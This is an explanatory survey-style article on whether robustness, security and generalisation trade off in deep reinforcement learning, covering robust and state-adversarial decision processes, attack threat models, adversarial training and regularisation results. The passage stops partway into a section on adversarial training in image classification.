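# Whether robustness, security and generalisation in deep reinforcement learning go together or trade off

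## What robustness, security and generalisation mean for a trained agent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, driving and energy management.

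Agents trained in this way often do well in the conditions they were trained in and worse elsewhere. A sensor may be noisy, or a motor weaker than the simulator assumed. An opponent may study the agent and look for situations in which it fails. The agent may also meet a road, a patient or a game level that was not in its training. Researchers discuss these problems under the names robustness, security and generalisation, and they disagree about whether progress on one brings progress on the others. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys robustness, safety and generalisation side by side and leaves the relation between them as an open question. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of researchers defining the terms differently.

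### How an agent makes decisions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution and a table of transition probabilities $P$. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. For a self-driving car, the state would include the position and speed of everything nearby, and the actions would be steering and braking. The car has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image or a GPS reading, which leaves much out and can be wrong.

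A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Its quality is its return, the total reward it can expect to earn:

$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\dots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the policy and the dynamics. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. Where it matters which transition produced the reward, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$. A policy's natural return is the return it earns when nothing disturbs it.

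Many training methods work through the action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$: the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the best achievable $Q$. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates are right, picking the action with the highest $Q$ gives a Bellman-optimal policy, which has the highest possible natural return from every state, but the procedure doesn't take disturbances into account.

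A table of $Q$ values needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is practical only for small problems. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades can take $256^{7056}$ forms, a number with about 17,000 digits. A neural network replaces the table with a function with adjustable weights that returns a value or an action for any image, including those that never came up in training. So a deep agent in a large environment mostly extrapolates. Korkmaz says this extrapolation is limited because no agent can explore the whole of a large decision process and because neural networks have defects of their own. For example, a small, well-chosen change to a network's input can alter its output a great deal.

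### Generalisation

Generalisation is performance in environments or conditions absent from training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a whole family of environments with one extra variable, the context $c$, which fixes the member of the family that the agent is in and stays constant within an episode. For an agent that recommends treatments, the context is the patient. For a simulated robot it might be friction and weight. Training uses some contexts and testing uses others, and the quantity of interest is an average:

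$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi,M_c)\big]$$

where $M_c$ is the environment with context $c$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of test contexts. The agent gets no further training in the test environments, which is why the field uses the term "zero-shot". In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the usual protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and then measures its return over the full range of levels.

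The test contexts may come from the same distribution as the training contexts, as in Procgen, or from a different one, as when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world. An agent can generalise in the first case and fail in the second. Kirk and colleagues add that generalisation is such a broad problem that improving it in some settings could harm it in others.

Researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is the return in training contexts minus the return in test contexts. A small gap does not show that a policy is good, because a policy that acts at random performs equally badly in both and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

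Other authors define generalisation more broadly. Korkmaz classifies it by the part of the decision process that changes, and counts a run with altered observations as a generalisation test even when an adversary altered them. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation. Such definitions partly settle, before any experiment, whether robustness and generalisation are one problem.

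### Robustness

Robustness is how well a policy keeps its return under a stated set of disturbances. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) identify five places where a change can enter one step of interaction: the starting state, the observation, the mechanism that carries out the policy, the dynamics and the reward. In their view, researchers who claim robustness should name the change they tested, because success under one change does not establish success under another.

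A designer must also choose whether to optimise for the average case or the worst case. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define the average case as the expected return over a distribution of altered environments, and the worst case as the lowest expected return over a set of such distributions. The average has the same form as $G(\pi)$ above, so average-case robustness and generalisation differ mainly in which alterations people have in mind. The worst case needs no probabilities, which designers seldom have, but the result depends on which distributions they include in the set. Schott and colleagues point out that an extremely large set pushes the best policy towards choosing all actions with equal probability, because it has to serve every conceivable environment at once.

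Where the dynamics are uncertain, the usual model is the robust Markov decision process. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, give its objective in one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

A policy's robust return is the return it earns under the dynamics in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ that are worst for that policy.

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent has two actions in a start state. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and from either the agent goes back to the start. Which action leads to the good state is fixed, but the agent does not know which it is. Suppose the agent was trained under one of the two arrangements, and set $\gamma=0.9$. A policy that always repeats the action that was rewarded in training has a natural return of 4.74 and a robust return of 0. A policy that chooses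 at random on every visit to the start has a return of 2.37 under either arrangement, and no policy without memory has a better worst case. A policy that chooses at random once and then uses what it learned has a return of 4.29 under either arrangement, so memory recovers most of the natural return lost by choosing at random every time.

The worst-case return is harder to compute in larger problems. Grand-Clément proves that for a general uncertainty set, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly in every case. Theorists therefore often assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the worst dynamics for each state separately. This makes the calculation manageable, but it also allows combinations that may be physically impossible, such as a robot whose load is heavy in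 one position and light in the next.

For false observations the standard model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In the robust process the agent sees the true state and the world behaves differently. In the state-adversarial process the world behaves as before and the agent sees the wrong state. The adversary may replace the true state $s$ with any member of a perturbation set $B(s)$, often all the inputs within a small distance of $s$. The value of a policy under its strongest adversary is then

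$$\tilde V_{\pi}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The policy acts on the false state $\hat s$, but the true state $s$ determines everything else. For example, a car that receives a wrong satellite position steers as if that position were correct, and hits a wall at its actual location.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy environment with three states to show how far the two kinds of value can diverge. When an adversary swaps the states the agent sees, the Bellman-optimal policy gets no reward because every action it takes is wrong. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores what it sees. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no optimal robust policy, meaning one that does best from every state against its own strongest adversary, among policies that look only at the current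 observation, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another.

Another of their theorems shows that the largest loss of value to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. A policy that acts alike on similar inputs therefore keeps most of its natural return, provided that change is small enough. The constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, while the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities change by less than about one per cent. This makes the theorem more useful as a guide to designing policies than as a guarantee of their robustness.

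### Security and threat models

Security is how well an agent withstands an attacker who has goals, some knowledge and some access, and who can respond to the defence. A claim about security needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort attacks by similar headings:

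- The stage: does the attacker act during training or after deployment?
- The goal: to stop the system from working, to make it misbehave in a chosen way, or to extract private information.
- The capabilities, which include control of training data, of the model, of its inputs or of the source code, and permission to send queries and read the answers.
- The knowledge: a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its responses, and grey-box attackers fall in between.

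For an agent, one would add a limit on the attacker, such as how many observations they can alter in an episode or how many games they can play against the agent beforehand.

The attacks themselves fall into a few main classes.

- Altered observations: the attacker changes what a deployed agent sees, either to lower its return or to lure it into a particular state.
- Hostile opponents: the attacker controls another player in the same environment and trains that player against the fixed agent, as in work by Gleave and colleagues that Xu and colleagues describe. The agent's sensors stay accurate, and the trouble lies in what the opponent does.
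- Poisoned training: the attacker tampers with the rewards, the dynamics or the data from which the agent learns. One form is the backdoor, behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Copying of the policy: the attacker sends queries and builds an imitation from the answers, sometimes to prepare other attacks on it at leisure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report experiments in which attacks made for one learning algorithm kept much of their effect on agents trained with others.

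How far is all this from worst-case robustness? Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows and $U$ the attacker's own measure of success. The attacker looks at the finished policy and picks the best attack on it, and the designer is left with the return that follows:

$$\alpha^{\star}(\pi)\in\arg\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}U(\pi,\alpha),\qquad S(\pi)=J\big(\pi,\alpha^{\star}(\pi)\big)$$

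If the attacker wants only to lower the agent's return, then $U=-J$ and $S(\pi)$ equals the robust return over $\mathcal{A}$, so security and worst-case robustness are the same. They differ when the attacker has another goal, such as steering a delivery robot to a particular door. They also differ when the attacker can tamper with training, because the policy itself then depends on the attack. Copying may not lower the return at all, in which case measuring the return will not reveal it.

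Researchers can rarely compute an agent's minimum return over all allowed attacks. They test the attacks they have, and the lowest return they observe is an upper bound on that minimum. An adaptive attacker, who designs or trains the attack after the defence is in place, may push the return lower. Vassilev and colleagues note that many machine learning defences rest on evidence that they seem to work in practice, without the kind of proof that cryptographers can sometimes give.

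### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the returns of two policies for the same task.

| | Training conditions | New conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Policy B | 70 | 65 | 60 |

A generalises better when measured by return in new conditions, the measure Kirk and colleagues prefer. It scores 90 and B scores 65. B has the smaller generalisation gap, with a loss of 5 points compared with 10 for A, and does much better under attack. A paper that reported only the first two columns would therefore recommend A, while a paper on attacks would recommend B.

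Someone choosing between A and B might ask how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of all runs is attacked and the rest take place in new conditions, A averages $90-85q$ and B averages $65-5q$, so B is the better choice once $q$ passes about 31 per cent. This calculation assumes that $q$ is the same for both policies, but an attacker who gains from each success will attack more often when A is in use.

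The table also has no column for a compound shift, meaning an attack in new conditions, and neither policy's return there can be inferred from its other three figures. B's 60 is not a measure of security either. If the attack dates from before B's defence, 60 is B's return under one known disturbance, and an adaptive attacker might lower it.

### What "go together" can mean

The statement that two of these properties go together has at least three readings.

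Saying that two properties go together may mean that one implies the other, so that every policy with the first also has the second. One counterexample would be enough to refute this, and policy A would be one because it copes with new conditions but collapses under attack. A weaker implication follows from the definitions alone. If an uncertainty set contains every environment the agent will meet, the agent's average return over those environments cannot be lower than its worst-case return over the set. If policy B's true worst case over such a set were 60, B would average at least 60 in new conditions. This guarantee is only a lower bound and does not hold outside the set, and a policy can have a high average without it, as policy A does with 90.

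Another reading is that the properties tend to rise together in the policies that current methods produce. This is a statistical claim, so one exception does not refute it. Testing it requires many trained agents, and the result can change with the task, the algorithm and the strength of the disturbance.

The claim may also be that one policy can have all the properties at once. A single example is enough to prove this, but failures don't disprove it, since a better method might succeed. The answer also depends on which policies are allowed. In Grand-Clément's two-action problem, a policy without memory that favours the action from training loses a point of robust return for every point of natural return it gains. A policy that can remember one outcome earns 4.29 in both cases, against a maximum of 4.74.

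Xu and colleagues write that an intelligent agent usually requires robustness, safety and generalisation at the same time. This describes what users need, and it could be true whether the three properties go together or trade off.

Researchers often interpret this question differently. Some hold that worst-case training prepares an agent for new conditions, which assumes either that one property implies another or that returns rise together. Others find that adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the learner, harms ordinary performance, which is a result about present methods. Those who blame the training methods for this conflict argue that a single policy could have all the desired properties. Those who hold that each method protects only against the changes its designers had in mind deny that one property implies another. A conflict measured in today's agents is compatible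 with a proof that some policy avoids it.

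## The view that training for the worst case also prepares an agent for new conditions

New conditions may include a more slippery floor, a heavier load, or an action that yields less reward than the designer estimated. If an adversary had produced the same change during training, the agent would already have learned to cope with it. Researchers who expect robustness and generalisation to rise together build on this idea. They have tested it mostly on simulated robots. They have also shown mathematically that planning for bad cases amounts to regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the training objective to discourage extreme solutions. Regularisation is a standard remedy for overfitting, in which a learner fits the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on anything else.

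### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

A simulator never exactly matches the friction and masses of the real world. One remedy is to list everything that might differ and train on many combinations. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can list it all, and proposed treating every difference between the simulator and the real world as an extra force on the robot. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion.

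A change of mass works in a similar way. Leaving weight aside, a body of mass $m+\Delta$ under a force $F$ has an acceleration $\ddot{x}$ that satisfies

$$(m+\Delta)\,\ddot{x}=F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\,\ddot{x}=F-\Delta\,\ddot{x}$$

A body made heavier by $\Delta$ moves as the original would if an extra force $-\Delta\ddot{x}$ acted on it. An agent that withstands all such forces should therefore withstand changes in friction and mass, including ones nobody anticipated.

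There are far too many possible pushes to try them all. Pinto and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, the adversary, to find the harmful ones. At each step it sees the same state as the agent and applies a force at fixed points on the robot's body. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. With $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the goal is

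$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t,f_t)\Big]$$

where $f_t$ is the force at step $t$. Training goes as follows:

1. Start both networks with random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run both in the simulator, and improve the agent over several rounds.
3. Hold the agent fixed, and improve the adversary over several rounds.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until neither changes much.

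The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that always faced the same adversary could overfit to it. Training the two in alternation only approximates a solution to the max-min problem, since an exact solution would take far too much computation.

The limit on the adversary's force sets how pessimistic the training is. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary training. As the limit rises, the agent trains on a smaller and worse share of the situations it could meet. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and an unreasonably strong adversary can stop the agent from ever doing the task.

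They tested the method on five simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged "cheetah", a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts, with and without the adversary, using the same learning algorithm. The table gives the natural return of the best policy trained each way.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Vanilla training | With adversary |
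|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

Training with the adversary raised the best return by 7 per cent on the half-cheetah and 8 per cent on the walker, and lowered it by about 1 per cent on the swimmer and the hopper. The average return over all 50 runs was higher with the adversary on all four of the harder tasks. In these experiments, robustness therefore came with almost no loss of natural return, and sometimes with a gain.

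Pinto and colleagues then tested the agents under harder conditions. They froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. This attacker was adaptive, but it could only apply the kind of push used in adversarial training. The adversarially trained agents did better than the others. Next, the researchers changed the body's mass and the ground's friction, which had stayed constant during training. As friction moved away from its training value, the ordinary agents' returns fell sharply, and the adversarially trained agents' returns fell less. When mass and friction changed together, on the hopper and the half-cheetah, the adversarially trained agents did better in most combinations. The paper presents these results as graphs, without numerical values.

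The hopper's adversary could push only the foot, while the test changed the mass of the torso, so the benefit extended to a change that the adversary could not have copied exactly. Still, all these tests changed the mechanics of the body or the ground. The argument about forces applies to such changes, but not to a goal that moves or a camera that gives a false picture. Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that a policy robust to *all* disturbances would generalise, but an adversary with a limited force at a few fixed points cannot produce all disturbances.

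### Why a worst-case reward acts as a penalty

A mathematical link appears in an even simpler setting, where only the rewards are uncertain. Take one state with $n$ actions. The policy chooses action $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and the designer's estimate of its reward is $r_i$. The true reward is $r_i+\delta_i$, and all the designer knows about the shifts is that together they lie in a ball of radius $\rho$:

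$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\;\le\;\rho$$

This length is called the $\ell_2$ norm. The expected reward is the sum of a part the designer knows and a part the adversary controls:

$$\sum_i\pi_i(r_i+\delta_i)=\sum_i\pi_i r_i+\sum_i\pi_i\delta_i$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum cannot fall below $-\|\pi\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, and so cannot fall below $-\rho\,\|\pi\|_2$. The adversary reaches this limit by lowering each reward in proportion to the probability of its action, with $\delta_i=-\rho\,\pi_i/\|\pi\|_2$. Therefore

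$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\sum_i\pi_i(r_i+\delta_i)=\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\rho\,\|\pi\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected reward, with no adversary, minus a penalty that is largest for a policy that always takes the same action. The norm $\|\pi\|_2$ is 1 for such a policy and falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for one that chooses evenly among $n$ actions.

Suppose there are two actions with estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and $\rho=0.5$.

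| Probability of the first action | Reward if nothing shifts | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary uses its whole budget on that action and cuts the reward to 0.50. If the policy mixes the actions evenly, the adversary has to divide its budget and can lower each reward by only 0.35, which leaves about 0.55. The best guarantee, 0.56, comes from taking the first action about 65 per cent of the time. If nothing shifts, the even mix earns 0.10 less than always taking the first action, and the 65 per cent mix earns 0.07 less.

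The trade-off disappears when the possible shift is small. If $\rho$ is no larger than the gap between the two rewards, which is 0.2, always taking the first action also gives the best guarantee. Under this formula, whether natural and robust return agree or conflict therefore depends on how large the shift can be relative to the gap between the best action and the alternative.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove the corresponding result for a whole decision process. If the adversary may shift the rewards in each state separately, within a ball of radius $\rho_s$, the robust value of a policy obeys the usual Bellman equation with the penalty subtracted in every state:

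$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]-\rho_s\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$$

Uncertainty sets with other shapes lead to other penalties, and several familiar regularisers correspond to such a set. A designer can therefore start from the changes they want to protect against and derive the penalty from them.

If the transition probabilities in a state may also shift within a ball of radius $\rho^P_s$, Derman and colleagues subtract a second penalty, $\gamma\,\rho^P_s\,\|V\|_2\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$. It includes $\|V\|_2$ because a change in which state the agent reaches next does more harm when the values are larger in magnitude. The name "twice regularised" refers to the two penalties, the first on the policy alone and the second on both the policy and the values.

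In practice, the penalties take less computing time than an explicit search for the worst case. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with the search, and got the same values both ways. In one version of the algorithm, finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalties and 118.6 seconds with the search. They did not test the policies in changed environments in these experiments.

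For dynamics, the ball must also be small, because the proof that the calculation converges requires a radius below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is about 0.002 for 25 states and 0.0001 for 10,000. Measuring the shift with a different norm can remove the dependence on $N$, but the limit is still about 0.01. Moving from carpet to ice changes a robot's dynamics by much more than that.

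### Performance in new environments from the same source

The equivalence shows that worst-case planning and regularisation are the same calculation, but not that either helps in environments absent from training. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) gives a result that does show such a benefit.

Derman and Mannor suppose that each episode has its own dynamics, drawn from an unknown distribution $\mu$, just as patients differ in how they respond to treatment. The designer records $n$ episodes and estimates a table of transition probabilities from each. Planning for the average of these tables can lead to overfitting, because $n$ episodes may represent $\mu$ poorly. Derman and Mannor therefore plan for the worst distribution near that of the estimated tables. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution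 were a pile of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that does best under the worst distribution within a chosen radius, and $\hat J$ the return it earns there. The designer can calculate $\hat J$ from the recorded episodes. The theorem states that, with a suitable radius,

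$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[J(\hat\pi,P)\big]\;\ge\;\hat J\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\epsilon$$

The left-hand side is the average return in new environments, which is generalisation as Kirk and colleagues define it, and the right-hand side is a worst-case return. A robust calculation therefore gives a guarantee about generalisation, which is the most direct theoretical support for the link.

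The guarantee holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution $\mu$ as the recorded ones. It would cover new patients at the same clinic, but not patients in another country whose responses follow a different pattern.

It also needs a great deal of data. When $m > 2$, the required radius shrinks in proportion to $n_s^{-1/m}$, where $n_s$ is the number of recorded steps from a state and $m$ is the number of states times the number of actions. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much for five states and two actions, and about $10^{30}$ times as much for 25 states and four actions. Below a certain amount of data, the radius covers every distribution that the model allows, and the policy has to prepare for the worst dynamics it allows. The promise then still holds, but it may be too low to be useful.

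Derman and Mannor also connect this calculation to regularisation, though more loosely than the later equivalence. They show that the average value over the estimated tables, minus a penalty proportional to the radius, is never higher than the worst-case value. The designer can therefore plan with the simpler expression and keep the worst-case guarantee. The proofs cover tables and values that are linear in chosen features. Derman and Mannor leave deep networks to future work.

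### What common regularisers protect against

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms regularise the policy, usually to make the agent explore. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, show that such algorithms solve a worst-case problem even if their designers did not intend it. Their theorem covers a broad class of objectives, including some used for imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert. In each case, an imagined adversary picks a new reward function and incurs a penalty for departing from the original one. The best policy for the regularised objective is also optimal for the reward function the adversary picks. In soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that favours varied actions, the penalty rises exponentially as the adversary lowers a reward.

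Husain and colleagues show that, for soft actor-critic among others, the adversary's worst-case reward has the form $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Under the Bellman equation, this reward makes every action in a state equally good, so every policy is optimal for it, and optimality alone doesn't distinguish the regularised policy. The regularised policy is distinctive because, against it, the adversary has no better choice of reward than this one once the penalty on that choice is included.

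Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which rewards the adversary can choose. They study penalties on the distance between the policy and a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as one that picks every action equally often. The most common measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the actions the policy takes. If $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\Delta(s,a)$ the amount by which the adversary lowers a reward, the allowed changes satisfy

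$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\eta}\;\le\;1\quad\text{in every state}$$

For every reward function in this set, the policy earns at least the value of its regularised objective under the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of zero-shot generalisation.

With the earlier rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, an even reference policy and $\eta=1$, the best regularised policy takes the first action 55 per cent of the time. The adversary does the most harm by lowering the first reward and raising the second until both are 0.905. The policy is then guaranteed 0.905, compared with the 0.910 it would earn if the rewards did not change.

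This guarantee is much higher than the 0.56 in the earlier example because the adversary is much weaker. Under the constraint, it can lower one reward only by raising another, so it can never lower all the rewards in a state at once. The adversary with the $\ell_2$ ball can lower them all, and does so against the even mix. Two policies may therefore both be called "reward-robust" but protect against quite different changes.

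### Maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\eta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. An agent trained this way tends to learn several ways of doing a task, so some may still work when something blocks the others.

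Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this intuition into theorems. One of them shows that, for a particular set of altered rewards, the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst-case return. Another concerns altered dynamics, and it requires the designer to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,a)$$

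where $T$ is the length of an episode and every $r(s,a)$ must be positive. The logarithm makes low rewards weigh heavily: a drop from 1 to 0.1 costs as much as a drop from 10 to 1. The entropy of the next state favours places where the dynamics are already random, which an adversary finds harder to exploit. The maximum-entropy objective under $\bar r$ then gives a lower bound on the worst-case return under the original reward $r$. The adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy over the episode, so a policy that acts more randomly has a guarantee over a larger set.

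The pessimistic reward is hard to compute in general because it depends on the dynamics. If the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere, its second term is constant and the designer can drop it. Eysenbach and Levine add that their set of altered dynamics differs from the sets other researchers use, and that maximum-entropy learning may not be robust over those other sets. Derman and colleagues similarly call the relation weak because it holds only for specific uncertainty sets.

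The experiments bear more directly on new conditions than the theorems do. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, and Eysenbach and Levine then put an obstacle in the way. The agent from standard training had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent used many routes and often got round it. When the researchers moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent trained with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger displacements.

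In another test, both kinds of agent learned to put a peg into a hole, and a search procedure then found the most harmful direction in which to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the movement was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. On tasks with altered masses, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods that train against an explicit adversary. In these tests, learning a variety of solutions helped with both unfamiliar conditions and the worst case, but only up to a certain size of change.

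Brekelmans and colleagues have a reservation about the theorem on rewards. When the actions form a finite list, the worst-case reward under the entropy bonus is $r(s,a)-\eta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is never lower than the original reward because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. In the example with two actions, the "worst-case" reward is 1.598 for either action, higher than both original rewards. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees protection only against increases in reward, and the set of rewards it covers does not include the original reward.

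They solve this by measuring entropy relative to a uniform reference policy. This subtracts a constant, $\log 2\approx0.693$ when there are two actions and $\eta=1$, which turns 1.598 into the 0.905 found above. The correction changes the policy's stated guarantee but leaves the policy itself, and the observed behaviour of maximum-entropy agents, unchanged.

More entropy is not always better, however. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies the equivalence to the search for new molecules and proteins. An agent builds candidates piece by piece, and a computer model scores them in place of a laboratory test. The score is often wrong, and regularisation can protect against its errors. But Jiralerspong and colleagues show that entropy-based methods can favour many poor candidates over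 a good one. If an agent has built an excellent protein and could still add five amino acids, each one of 20 types, there are 3.2 million full-length extensions, and their combined weight can exceed that of stopping. Protecting against every error in the score had lowered quality too much, and a modified regulariser found better candidates that were still diverse.

### Where the guarantee stops

Like any worst-case guarantee, these hold only for changes inside the stated set, although an agent may still do well outside it, as the hopper did with a heavier torso. Researchers have since tested such methods under many more kinds of shift and developed training methods that cover several at once, but an agent that prepares for more changes has to give up more return when none of them occurs.

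Even inside the set, a better worst case does not always mean a better average. Eysenbach and Levine treat robust learning and generalisation as different problems for this reason. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the even mix has the better worst case, but it earns more than the fixed choice only if new conditions lower the first reward by more than 0.2 relative to the second. If shifts in either direction are equally likely, the fixed choice earns 0.10 more on average, the same margin as in training.

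Worst-case training therefore improves generalisation when the agent relies on something that new conditions tend to remove. Plausible examples are a gait tuned to one value of friction and a single route across a table. Whether new conditions are of this kind depends on the environment and cannot be inferred from the equivalence between robustness and regularisation.

Robustness to changed rewards is also different from robustness to altered observations. For example, suppose two states look almost alike. In the first, the left action gives a reward of 1 and the right action 0, and in the second these rewards are swapped. If the rewards in each state can shift within a ball of radius 0.5, the best reward-robust policy always takes the better action in each state, because the gap of 1 between the actions exceeds the radius. This policy guarantees a reward of at least 0.5. But if an attacker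 makes each state look like the other, as in the toy environment of Zhang and colleagues, the policy receives 0 even though the rewards have not changed.

The penalty could not have prevented this, because it is computed from the action probabilities in one state at a time and does not measure how they differ between inputs that an attacker can swap. A policy can therefore have the best possible guarantee against altered rewards but no guarantee against an attacker who alters a few pixels.

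## The view that adversarial training makes agents cope worse with ordinary change

Most defences against altered pixels disturb the agent's observations during training or add a penalty that imitates such a disturbance. Some researchers think an agent trained this way copes worse with ordinary changes, such as a brighter screen or a tilted camera, than an agent with no defence. Ezgi Korkmaz made this claim in a 2021 workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, and has since developed it with experiments on Atari games and with proofs. Researchers had earlier raised a similar worry in image classification.

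### The trade-off in image classification

Adversarial training of an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, replaces each training picture with the most harmful picture within a small distance of it and requires the same label. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this raises accuracy on attacked test pictures from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but lowers accuracy on untouched test pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The adversarially trained network labels every training picture correctly, with and without an attack, so the network being too small does not explain its lower accuracy on untouched test pictures.

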